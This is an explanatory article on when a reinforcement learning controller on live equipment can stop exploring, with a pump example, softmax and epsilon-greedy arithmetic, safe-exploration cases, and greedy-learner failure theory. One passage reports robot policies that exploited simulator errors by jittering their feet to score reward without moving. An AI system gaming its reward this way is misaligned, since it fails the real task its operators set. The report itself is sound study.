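# When a reinforcement learning policy may stop exploring on a live physical system

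## What it means to explore or to act greedily on a live system

Reinforcement learning methods train a controller by trial and error. The controller takes an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its later choices to increase the total score. Researchers mostly do this in simulators, where a bad trial wastes only computing time. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* that most existing studies in their field test such controllers only in simulation.

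On a live system, meaning equipment in real operation, each action has real consequences and cannot be replayed. Exploring can waste energy or damage a machine, but it can also reveal a better way to run it. Setting the controller's temperature parameter to zero stops exploration and makes the controller act greedily, always taking the action it currently rates highest. Whoever approves that step has to judge when the risks of exploring outweigh what the controller could still learn from it.

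### States, actions, rewards and values

In a simple example, a controller sets a pump that pushes cooling water through a machine to low, medium or high speed once a minute. The *state* is what the controller observes when it chooses, such as the temperature of the water going in and coming out, the load on the machine, and the pump's current speed. Real installations have more measurements. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that read 50 sensor values every five minutes to run the chiller plants of two large facilities. Even a long list of measurements leaves things out. In the factory heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied, three temperature sensors per storage tank could not show exactly how much heat a tank held, because the water inside settles into layers.

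The *action* is the command that the controller then sends. For the pump, it is a speed. Luo and colleagues' controller set twelve quantities at once. Lademann and colleagues' controller had three options for each of four devices, or 81 combinations, and chose again every 180 seconds.

The policy receives a *reward* after each action, a number computed by a formula the designers fix in advance. For the chiller plants, the reward was the energy consumption with a minus sign. For the heating network, it was a weighted sum of gas, electricity and maintenance costs, plus penalties for events such as wrong temperatures and switching machines on. For the pump, we assume a reward of about 0.1 in an ordinary minute, a little less when the pump draws more power, and strongly negative when the machine overheats.

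Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the controller aims for the highest expected value of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99 and one decision a minute, a reward an hour away counts for 55 percent as much as an immediate one, and the controller in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 minutes ahead. A steady reward of 0.1 a minute then has a discounted total of 10. To account for a whole day of changing electricity prices, the designers would need a γ nearer 0.9993. Lademann and colleagues say that one likely reason their controller did not exploit volatile energy prices is that its discount factor gave the future too little weight.

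A *policy* is the rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. It can name one action for each state, or it can give each action a probability, π(a | s). The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total future reward, discounted as above, that the controller can expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Nobody hands the controller the true action values. It has estimates, and it improves them with experience. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, moves the estimate for the action just taken a small step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

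Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here the maximum runs over all actions b, and η is the step size.

Suppose that on an ordinary afternoon the pump's estimated values are 10.0 for medium speed, 9.8 for high speed, which uses more power, and 7.0 for low speed, which may let the machine overheat. Medium is the *greedy action*, the one with the highest estimated value, and taking it is *exploitation*. *Exploration* means running the pump at high or low speed to learn from the result. The *action gap* is the difference in true value between the best action and the next best, which is 0.2 if the estimates are right.

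*Regret* is the total reward lost over time compared with always acting optimally, including reward lost to actions taken in order to learn. Each step adds the true value of the best action in that state minus the true value of the action taken. If the pump's estimates are right, a minute at high speed adds 0.2 and a minute at low speed adds 3.0. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, defines regret more loosely as the shortfall against a reference policy. On either definition, regret includes only what the reward measures. If the designers left bearing wear out of the reward, a controller can ruin the pump and still have very little regret.

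Control engineers will know much of this under other names. As Murphy points out, they call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they minimise costs where reinforcement learning maximises rewards.

### Three ways to explore

The simplest recipe is *epsilon-greedy*. With a small probability ε the controller draws an action at random, each with the same chance, and otherwise it takes the greedy one. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the most widely used exploration rules. Since the random draw can also land on the greedy action, the probabilities with K actions are

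greedy action: 1 − ε + ε/K  
each other action: ε/K

and the program code of *CoupVisor* (2026), a decision-support system, computes them in exactly this way. With ε = 0.1 the pump runs at medium speed 93.3 percent of the time and at each of the other speeds 3.3 percent, or 48 minutes a day. Some versions draw only among the actions that are not greedy. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) uses such a variant. At a setting of 0.1 the two hardly differ (93.3 against 90 percent at medium speed), but at a setting of 1 the ordinary rule picks all three speeds equally often and the variant never picks the best one.

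Epsilon-greedy makes no distinction between a near miss and a plainly bad idea: the pump gets as many minutes at low speed as at high. *Softmax* exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, ties the probability of each action to its estimated value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum again runs over all actions b. The *temperature* τ sets how randomly the controller draws its actions. At temperature 1, the pump's three estimates give probabilities of about 0.535 for medium, 0.438 for high and 0.027 for low. At 0.1, they become 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0.

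The table compares the rules, assuming the estimates are correct and stay the same for a whole day of 1,440 decisions.

| Rule | Medium (10.0) | High (9.8) | Low (7.0) | Minutes a day at low speed | Value lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 48 | 154 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.535 | 0.438 | 0.027 | 38 | 241 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | practically 0 | 0 | 34 |
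| Greedy, τ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, softmax runs the pump at low speed less often than epsilon-greedy but still loses more, because it spends over ten hours a day at a speed that is slightly too high. The better choice depends on whether the operator is more worried about rare bad minutes or steady small waste. The last row shows no loss only because the table assumes the estimates are correct.

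Murphy's comparison of the two rules also shows that they respond differently to small changes in the estimates. With two actions and ε = 0.1, epsilon-greedy chooses the better-rated action 95 percent of the time, whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. If a small update reverses the order of the closer pair, the two actions' probabilities swap at once. Under softmax at temperature 1, the same update lowers the first action's probability only from 55 percent to just under 50 percent. A controller whose probabilities change gradually jolts the equipment less, though it also spends more time on the second-best action.

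The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* gives the usual argument for softmax, that effort should go into telling the promising actions apart. It also notes that neither rule accounts for how often the controller has tried an action, so an estimate of 7.0 gets the same probability after a thousand trials as after one unlucky trial. Other methods track this uncertainty. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues trained several neural networks on the same data and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It mostly took the action with the best score after a deduction for uncertainty. With probability ε, it instead sampled from a softmax in which uncertainty raised an action's score, so that these trials favored actions on which the networks disagreed most.

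Both rules need a list of actions to draw from, and a variable-speed pump has none, since its speed can take any value in a range. In that case the policy computes a single preferred speed μ(s), and the designers add *exploration noise*, random variation that lets the controller learn:

a = μ(s) + σz

where z is a fresh draw from the normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the variation. With a preferred speed of 60 percent and σ = 5, about two commands in three fall between 55 and 65 percent. About one in 370 misses by more than 15 points, which at one command a minute happens four times a day. Designers usually cut off any value outside the range that the pump permits. Gaussian trials stay close to home, so such a controller would learn next to nothing about running at 30 percent. Setting σ to zero has the same effect here as a temperature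 of zero has on softmax.

### What happens at temperature zero

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the term for the best-rated action makes the limit easier to see. Each action then has the weight exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is how far its estimate falls below the highest one, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Medium speed has Δ = 0, so its weight is 1 at every temperature. High speed has Δ = 0.2, so its weight is 0.82 at temperature 1, 0.14 at 0.1 and about 0.000000002 at 0.01. At 0.01, the pump would run at high speed roughly once in 900 years. As τ goes to zero, the weight of every action with a positive Δ goes to zero, and the greedy action gets all the probability. If two actions tie for first place, they share it equally.

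The formula divides by zero when the temperature is exactly zero, so software has to handle that case separately. *Game-Theoretic Gradient Control for Robust Neural Network Training* (2025) defines zero temperature as a strictly greedy choice with no exploration. The *CoupVisor* code never lets the temperature fall below one millionth, which has the same effect for the pump.

Only the ratio Δ/τ matters, and Δ depends on the units of the reward. If the pump's designers switch the reward from euros to cents, every estimate grows a hundredfold and a temperature of 1 behaves as 0.01 did before. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the temperature alone how much a controller explores.

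Authors also define the temperature differently. *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (2026) multiplies the estimates by τ where most authors divide, so a larger τ there means less randomness. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) also uses its "temperature parameter" as a multiplier, and very low values mean pure exploration. Under that convention, a setting of zero would run the pump at each speed a third of the time, with 480 minutes a day at low speed. Anyone who checks a controller should read the formula in its code before assuming that a temperature of zero turns exploration off.

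Designers often lower the temperature gradually during learning, so that the controller moves from choosing almost uniformly to choosing almost greedily. This often works, but no single schedule suits every problem. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues that, for any schedule in which all actions share a temperature that moves in only one direction, there are problems with few actions on which regret keeps growing in proportion to time. They addressed this by giving each action its own amount of randomness, with more for the actions that the controller has tried less.

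### Stopping the trials and stopping the learning

Setting the temperature to zero changes how the controller picks actions, but not how it updates its estimates. Updating depends on a separate setting, either the step size η or the schedule on which engineers retrain a neural network. People often confuse these two decisions.

A *greedy learner* always takes the greedy action but keeps updating its estimates, so its behaviour can still change. Suppose the pump briefly overheats at medium speed, giving a reward of −2.9, and the best action in the next state is again worth 10.0. The update target is then −2.9 + 0.99 × 10.0 = 7.0, and a step size of 0.1 lowers the estimate for medium from 10.0 to 9.7. If the conditions are the same a minute later, the greedy action is high speed, at 9.8. The pump changes speed without a random draw or a rise in the exploration temperature. Low speed stays untried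 as long as its estimate remains the lowest, so if that estimate is wrong, the error may never be corrected and the controller can get stuck with a worse speed. This holds for estimates in a table. In a neural network, an update for one action also shifts the estimates of others, so low speed could become the greedy action without ever being tried.

A *frozen greedy policy* always takes the greedy action and no longer learns. The pump's speed still changes with the state, but the same state always produces the same speed. This makes a frozen greedy policy easier to test than a greedy learner, whose policy may have changed by the day after the test.

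Learning can also stop while random choice continues. The random actions can then make control worse without improving the policy, unless someone records the results and trains on them later. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues explored as it ran, and each day the engineers retrained its networks on all the data collected so far. Setting its ε to zero while keeping the daily retraining would have made it a greedy learner. Stopping the retraining as well would have made it a frozen greedy policy.

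The danger of random actions is a reason to stop exploring, but not to stop learning. Whether to stop learning depends on how much the equipment changes and on whether someone needs a fixed policy to approve. Lademann and colleagues trained their controller in a simulator and left learning on the real network for later, since it would need methods for safe exploration. They also observe that industrial energy systems keep changing as machines lose efficiency, operators add components and tariffs move, so a controller may need retraining. A frozen policy does not adapt to these changes by itself, and a greedy learner adapts only to the extent that the actions it already favours produce evidence of them.

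## What exploratory actions can do to running equipment

Running the cooling pump slowly for a minute to see what happens does almost no harm when the machine is idling, but a great deal if the machine overheats. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described this as the problem of *safe exploration*, which is how to keep exploratory actions from doing harm, perhaps irreversible, that outweighs what the controller gains by exploring. Their example was a cleaning robot, which should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

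Common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid harmful actions. Epsilon-greedy sometimes picks an action at random. R-max treats an untried action as excellent until experience shows otherwise, so a pump controller using R-max would deliberately try a low speed it had never used. Engineers often add fixed overrides, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for a power grid controller.

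### Trips and shutdowns

A single command can cause a machine's protective equipment to switch it off. In the robot joint that *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control* (2023) describes, the motor controller cuts all commands if the joint turns more than 0.35 radians (20 degrees) to either side or the force exceeds 1,700 newtons. Such a trip protects the hardware, but the machine may stay off until someone resets it. *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024) describes a pendulum on a motorised cart that shuts down when the cart travels too far, and the user has to reset it. *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration* (2021) treats emergency shutdowns as a normal part of training, especially early on. Each shutdown ends a training run, and the next run begins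 after the restart. These interruptions are tolerable in a laboratory, but when a cooling pump trips, the machine it cools has to stop too.

Some engineers have let controllers find operating limits by exceeding them. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, describes controllers that learned from scratch to steer particle beams on two real machines at CERN, the European physics laboratory. On one machine, training with eleven adjustable settings took about half an hour. Whenever the controller's actions exceeded an operating limit, the run ended and a new one began. According to the survey, this approach does not guarantee safety, and most uses of reinforcement learning on accelerators have the same weakness.

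Human operators also trip safety limits. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators retuning a proton accelerator by hand at the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland set off 13 interlocks, which are automatic safety cut-offs, during four configuration changes that took 76 minutes. Seven of the interlocks came during the hardest change. A fair assessment of an exploring controller compares its trips with a record like this one. To train their own controller, Haj Tahar and colleagues ran the beam at 20 microamperes, one percent of the current at which the operators optimised the machine, so that an unstable beam would make less of the equipment radioactive.

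It can be hard to know in advance which actions will break a limit. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, studied a heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric vehicle. Liquid droplets at the compressor's inlet or excessive temperature at its outlet can damage it, and the outlet pressure has to stay below 21 bar. The engineers knew the lower end of the safe range for the setting their controller adjusts. The upper end changes with the operating conditions, so a setting that is safe on a mild day may not be safe on a hot one. Garg and colleagues note that, for this reason, engineers usually limit random exploration of systems with safety limits to a simulator.

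### Wear from rapid changes

Exploration can also damage equipment without exceeding any limit. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) worked with a humanoid robot whose flexible neck is moved by four tendons. They first used the standard method, which adds fresh random noise to every command, but had to stop the experiment early because the rapid changes were rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. The controller sent 30 commands a second. Each command could change a tendon's force by at most 5 newtons, and the software kept the forces between 10 and 40 newtons, but neither limit restricted how often the commands changed direction.

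Much of this wear yields no information. A heavy mechanism cannot follow commands that change many times a second, so successive random pushes partly cancel out, and the robot shakes without going anywhere new. In simulated walking tasks, Raffin and colleagues used the average squared difference between successive commands as a stand-in for wear and found independent noise roughly doubled it. The problem is milder for the variable-speed pump. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a new draw each minute, two successive commands typically differ by about 7 points, so the motor keeps speeding up and slowing down all day even if the preferred speed never changes.

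In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that learns to walk in about an hour from its own experience. They cut the opening phase of purely random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions could damage the robot. A leg still broke during one learning run, possibly because a screw was missing. The robot also wore holes in its feet, and its steps ground dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction. Ordinary walking would have caused some of these changes too, but they mean that the robot's early experience came from a slightly different machine than the one it ended up controlling.

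### States with no way back

Some damage comes from a series of actions, none of which looks dangerous by itself. A diving helicopter runs out of room to pull out some time before it hits the ground. Similarly, if the pump runs at low speed for several minutes, the water could heat up until it boils and vapour collects in the pump, and then even high speed may not restore the flow. A rule that checks only the current temperature may react too late.

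The Open Ant got stuck in less serious ways. Its power and data cables sometimes wrapped around its legs, and an experimenter had to pause the run, untangle the robot and put it back at the start. If it rolled onto its back, it could keep walking, but only with the full range of movement in its knees, so limiting that range to protect the joints could have left it stuck there.

These reports describe more nuisances than disasters, partly because of the machines involved. The pendulum is a teaching device designed to survive bad commands, and Lupu and colleagues gave their robot oversized motors so that it could withstand exploration. Lademann and colleagues, whose heating network belongs to a research factory, expect further technical and organisational difficulties in ordinary production plants. The reports therefore provide little evidence of what random actions would do to equipment that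 was not built to withstand them.

### Exploration that is consistent over time

Amodei and colleagues also warned that a controller that explores coherently, following one bad plan for a long time, could do more harm than one that acts at random. Suppose the pump can run at low speed for one minute without harm but overheats after ten in a row. With ε = 0.1, independent draws put the pump at low speed for 48 minutes a day, but ten in a row would occur about once in a billion years. A rule that spends the same 48 minutes at low speed in ten-minute trials would overheat the pump about five times a day.

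Consistent exploration is popular because it reaches further. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) moved a simulated robot arm by noise alone, in runs of 50 steps. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 centimetres with independent noise and 61.4 centimetres with strongly correlated noise, in which a push one way tends to continue. The correlated noise also made the motion far less jerky. López and Cruz recommend such noise for robots, but acknowledge that it can drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace. They rank the methods by learning, final performance and jerk, so these collisions do not count directly.

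Smoother exploration noise reduces jitter but makes each disturbance last longer. Raffin and colleagues saved their experiment by smoothing the noise, and the robot then trained for two hours. Jitter is probably the greater danger for a tendon or a gearbox, and persistence for a slow system such as a tank of hot water. The evidence on jitter comes from a real robot that was wearing out, while the case for persistence still rests mostly on reasoning and simulation.

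### Counting the exposure

How often an exploring controller takes a bad action depends on the exploration rule, the number of decisions and how long it runs. With one decision a minute, the pump's controller makes 1,440 decisions a day. At ε = 0.01, it makes about 14 of them at random, and about 5 of those select low, the worst speed. Softmax at temperature 1 selects low 38 times a day.

Now suppose that one low-speed minute in a thousand causes a shutdown, independently of the others.

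| Rule | Minutes a day at low speed | Average time between shutdowns | Shutdowns a year | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.01 | 4.8 | 208 days | 1.8 | 13% |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 38 | 26 days | 14 | 68% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 48 | 21 days | 18 | 76% |

A month's trial at ε = 0.01 would most likely pass without a shutdown, but the chance of at least one within a year is 83 percent. Fifty such pumps would have a shutdown about every four days on average.

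Faster controllers accumulate random actions much sooner. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this point about a controller that decides when to hand over to a backup. Even with a low ε, the controller can choose randomly at every step, and one run has hundreds or thousands of steps. With two actions and ε = 0.01, the chance of at least one random handover in a thousand steps is over 99 percent. In one of Lupu and colleagues' experiments, the robot chose an action every half second with ε = 0.255, which gives about 2,400 random choices in an 80-minute trial. The pump would make fewer than that in five months at ε = 0.01.

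The figure of one in a thousand is an average, so the risk may be much higher at some times than at others. If all of the shutdowns happen in the hottest 72 minutes of the day, one low-speed minute in 50 causes a shutdown during that period. A controller that stopped exploring for those 72 minutes would avoid all of these shutdowns and lose only 5 percent of its trials.

Rare accidents are also hard to learn from. Suppose a shutdown reduces reward by 500 units, about as much as three and a half days of normal operation produce. A one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown then lowers the true value of low speed by 0.5. But at ε = 0.01 the controller waits 208 days on average for its first shutdown, and until then its estimate for low speed is likely to be about 0.5 too high. When the shutdown comes, an update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the estimate by about 50 at once, which is far too much.

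### When the greedy action is the dangerous one

Setting the temperature to zero would remove all the shutdowns in the table if the estimates are right. But the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

Suppose all three pump speeds are truly worth 10.0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the controller picks the highest of the three, which averages 10.85 because it is usually one that erred upwards. The effect grows with the number of options. With 81 equally good actions, the number of combinations in Lademann and colleagues' heating network, the highest estimate would be about 2.4 too high on average.

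The effect favours actions that the controller has rarely tried, because their estimates are the least certain. In the earlier example, the true values were 10.0 for medium speed, 9.8 for high and 7.0 for low. If the controller knows the first two exactly, and single trials at low speed have a standard deviation of 4, the average of four trials has a standard deviation of 2. That average has a 6.7 percent chance of exceeding 10.0, which would make low speed look best. After a hundred trials the standard deviation falls to 0.4, and the chance of this mistake is practically zero.

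The 6.7 percent probability applies separately in each state, because the controller keeps separate estimates for each one. If there are 200 equally common states, and the controller has tried low speed four times in each, low speed will look best in about 13 of them. A frozen greedy policy always runs the pump at low speed in those states, for a total of about 96 minutes a day. That is twenty times the low-speed exposure from random draws at ε = 0.01. At one shutdown per thousand low-speed minutes, the machine would stop about every ten days, even with no random actions.

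A greedy learner would usually correct such an error after some bad minutes, but the frozen policy repeats it whenever the state returns.

Q-learning can also spread these errors from state to state, because each update uses the highest estimate in the next state. If random error raises that maximum by 0.01 in every state, the excess builds up to about 1.0 when γ is 0.99. The excess is usually uneven, so it can change the ranking of actions, which an equal excess everywhere would not. The TD3 algorithm reduces overestimation by training two value networks and using the lower of their estimates, and the method Raffin and colleagues used on their robot includes the same correction.

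Simulators have errors, and a controller trained to get the highest reward tends to exploit them. In Lupu and colleagues' early experiments, some policies earned high rewards in the simulator by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, which did not move the real robot forward. After correcting the simulator, they tested policies on the robot that ranged from mediocre to best in simulation. The best one in simulation came sixth on the robot. Lademann and colleagues plan to make more use of recorded operating data so that their controller depends less on a detailed simulation.

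The estimates are least reliable in conditions the controller has never encountered. Amodei and colleagues describe a controller that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently detects a shortage in one region. The pump's controller could make the same kind of mistake in its first heat wave. A neural network produces a value for every speed, even at temperatures absent from its training data. With the sampling temperature set to zero, the controller chooses the speed with the highest value every minute until the weather changes or someone intervenes.

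## How a controller that stops exploring too early gets stuck

Suppose a pump has two settings. In any minute, one keeps the machine within its temperature limits with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for a minute within the limits and 0 otherwise. A greedy learner tries each setting for one minute and from then on runs whichever has the higher average reward. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the better setting fails its only trial and the worse one succeeds, so their averages are 0 and 1. The worse setting's average then falls towards 0.5, but after one success it can never reach 0, so the learner never tries the better setting again.

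Each minute on the worse setting loses 0.2 on average, so this unlucky start adds 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 a minute to the expected loss, forever. If both trials fail and the learner breaks ties at random, whichever setting succeeds first stays ahead forever, and 42 percent of the time that is the worse setting. Including this case raises the chance of getting stuck to about 21 percent and the expected loss to 0.0425 a minute. If both trials succeed, a later run of failures can still make the learner abandon the better setting permanently.

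By comparison, an epsilon-greedy controller with ε = 0.1 would run the worse setting 5 percent of the time once its estimates were right, losing an average of 0.01 per step. Exploring forever is wasteful, but in this example it loses less than a third of what the greedy learner loses by not exploring at all.

The loss persists because a greedy learner runs only the setting it rates highest, which corrects overestimates but leaves underestimates of other settings in place.

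### Decoys

Whether a greedy learner recovers from a bad start depends on what it can learn about the other actions from the results of one. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when it does. A bandit is a decision problem with no changing state, in which the controller repeatedly picks one of K actions and receives a noisy reward. In their main setting, the designers have a finite list of candidate reward functions, one of which is true. After starting with some warm-up data, the greedy algorithm finds the candidate that best fits all the data by least squares in each round, and takes the action with the highest reward under that candidate.

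The two pump settings also show what the list of candidates changes. Suppose each reward is now its mean plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The designers know that the two means add up to 1.2, and they have narrowed the possibilities to two candidates, (0.7, 0.5), which is true, and (0.3, 0.9), which is false. An unlucky warm-up can make the false candidate fit better. The learner then runs the second setting and expects an average reward of 0.9, but the rewards average 0.5, and after a while the false candidate no longer fits.

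Suppose the false candidate is (0.3, 0.5) instead. If the single warm-up reward from the first setting falls below 0.5, which happens 42 percent of the time, the false candidate fits better, and the learner runs the second setting. Both candidates predict a reward of 0.5 there, so no later result can distinguish them, and the learner never switches back to the first.

Slivkins and colleagues call a candidate like (0.3, 0.5) a *decoy*. Its favourite action is not the best one in reality, but it gives the correct reward for that action. In symbols, with f* the true function, a* its best action, and a_dec the best action under the decoy f_dec,

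f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*)

A problem is *self-identifiable* if learning the exact mean reward of any suboptimal action is enough to show that the action is suboptimal. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy.

Their central theorem has two parts. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy algorithm's expected regret after t rounds is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t)

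for any warm-up data. Here T₀ is the number of warm-up rounds, and Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between the true function and any other candidate on any action. If there is a decoy and the warm-up consists of one sample per action, there is some probability p > 0 that the algorithm takes the decoy's action in every round from then on. Expected regret is then at least (t − T₀) · p · (f*(a*) − f*(a_dec)), which grows in proportion to time.

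To prove the first part, suppose the algorithm has taken a suboptimal action many times. The action's average observed reward is then very likely within Γ/2 of its true mean. Any candidate that assigns this action a different mean is off from the true mean by at least Γ, so it fits the data worse than the true function does. The best-fitting candidate must therefore have the right mean for this action. Since there is no decoy, that candidate gives some other action a higher mean, so the algorithm does not choose this one again.

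The second part requires two unlucky events. During the warm-up, each action other than the decoy's must return a reward close to the value the decoy assigns to it. Afterwards, the running average for the decoy's action must stay close to its true mean forever. If both events happen, the decoy fits best in every round. Each event has a positive probability, and the two are independent because they concern samples of different actions, so the probability of both is positive.

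That probability may be very small, since the theorem's lower bound on it is only e^(−O(K/Γ²)). In the pump example with the decoy, setting the unspecified constant to 1 gives a bound of about four in a million, while the actual chance is at least 42 percent. The theorem therefore shows that a greedy learner can get stuck, but gives almost no indication of how often. "Failure" also refers to expected regret with a very small warm-up, so the result does not imply that a controller with thousands of samples of every action is in much danger. How many samples are enough is a separate question.

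Slivkins and colleagues apply the theorem to several common structures, including rewards that are linear in the setting and rewards that change only gradually between neighbouring settings. The greedy algorithm fails on almost all instances of both. It does better in some problems where outside conditions vary a lot, which the next section covers. Slivkins and colleagues also show that any algorithm that avoids clearly pointless actions succeeds on a self-identifiable problem, so the greedy algorithm's success there is mostly due to the problem.

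There is a partial result for infinite families of candidate functions, where the best-fitting function may keep changing forever while the chosen action stays the same. Changing estimates are therefore not a reliable sign that a greedy learner is still comparing its options.

The theory also covers problems where the controller observes more than the reward, including reinforcement learning over repeated episodes. In these problems, a decoy is a complete model of the equipment that predicts the same distribution of rewards and observations as the true model when the controller follows the decoy's optimal policy.

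### A feedback controller that confirms its own mistake

Decoys of this kind are easy to find in ordinary feedback control. Let x be the deviation of the cooling water from its target temperature, and let u be how far the controller cuts the pump's speed below normal, both in suitable units. Each minute

x′ = ax + bu + w

where x′ is the next deviation, a is the share of the deviation that persists, b is the effect of the speed cut, and w is a random disturbance with variance 1. The controller pays a cost of x² + u² every minute and wants the lowest average cost. For systems of this type the best policy is proportional, u = Kx, and K is called the *gain*. A negative gain speeds up the pump when the water is too warm.

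Substituting u = Kx gives x′ = (a + bK)x + w, so data collected with a fixed gain K can identify only the sum a + bK, however long the controller runs. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) starts from this observation. It studies certainty-equivalent control, which estimates a and b from the data and uses the gain that would be best if the estimates were exactly right. This method is the counterpart of a greedy learner.

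For any stable gain, the average cost is

(1 + K²) / (1 − (a + bK)²)

Suppose the true values are a = b = 1. The lowest possible cost is then 1.618, at K = −0.618. If the learner instead estimates a = 0.77 and b = 0.5, minimising the same formula gives K = −0.461. The learner predicts that a share 0.77 − 0.5 × 0.461 = 0.539 of each deviation will remain after a minute, which matches the true share, 1 − 0.461 = 0.539. The predicted and actual costs are also both about 1.71. The learner's predictions therefore match the data, even though its estimates are wrong and the running cost is 5.6 percent higher than it needs to be.

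The predicted and true shares differ slightly, at 0.5394 and 0.5387. At one measurement a minute, the statistical error in the measured share would take more than three years to shrink to the size of this difference. Even then, lowering the estimate of a to 0.7696 would make the shares match exactly but would not noticeably improve the gain.

The pair (0.77, 0.5) is not a special case. For every gain between −1 and 0, there is exactly one pair of estimates that makes the gain look optimal and predicts the response correctly:

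b = K²(2 + K) / ((1 + K²)(1 + K))  
a = 1 + K − bK

| Gain K | Estimated a | Estimated b | Share of a deviation that persists, predicted and true | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 79% |
| −0.3 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 32% |
| −0.461 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.539 | 5.6% |
| −0.618 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.382 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 2.07 | 2.34 | 0.20 | 5.6% |

The worst results in the table occur when the learner greatly underestimates the pump's effect. It then barely uses the pump, so it collects no evidence that the pump works better than estimated.

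The same problem appears in the algebra of least squares. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, a tutorial, write the estimation error using the inverse of a matrix that sums the squares and products of x and u. With u = Kx, the matrix is the sum of x² times

[ 1  K ]  
[ K  K² ]

and its determinant is K² − K² = 0, so it has no inverse. Control engineers say that the data lack *persistency of excitation*, meaning that the inputs have not moved the system in enough independent ways. The software may not report an error. If it adds a small penalty on large estimates, as Vignola and colleagues' algorithm does, it returns an answer anyway.

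In practice, a certainty-equivalent learner's gain K shifts a little with each new estimate, and data from two different gains can separate a from b. But these shifts become smaller as data accumulate, and the learner is not guaranteed to reach the right values before they do. Vignola and colleagues cite two classical papers on this question. Lin, Kumar and Seidman argued in 1985 that such controllers can fail to reach the best gain when the cost criterion is not minimum output variance. Polderman found in 1986 that, with quadratic costs like the one used here, reaching the best gain generally requires identifying the true parameters.

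Exploration noise solves the problem because u = Kx + σz is no longer an exact multiple of x. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR*, give a formula for how much the noise raises the average cost. In the pump example, noise with variance σ² raises it by (1 + b²P)σ², where P is the average cost without noise. At σ = 0.1 and K = −0.461, the increase is 0.027, or 1.6 percent, for as long as the noise lasts. After a week of one-minute steps at that gain, the estimate of b would have a standard error of about 0.1, easily small enough to rule out 0.5.

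Vignola and colleagues call an estimation error *invisible* if data collected under the best controller cannot reveal it, and *harmless* if the controller computed from the wrong estimate does practically as well as the best one. Certainty equivalence can learn quickly when every invisible error is harmless, a condition called *controller identifiability*. The pump example does not meet this condition, but it would if the cost did not include u².

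### Less information near the best controller

Several papers from 2026 show that a controller's danger of getting stuck can grow as it approaches the best gain, because good control often removes the variation it learns from.

In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) measure learning by *Fisher information*, roughly how precisely data can determine an unknown parameter. They describe linear systems on which a near-optimal gain yields zero information about a parameter that the best gain depends on. Collecting more data under the same policy does not help, but adding noise to the inputs does.

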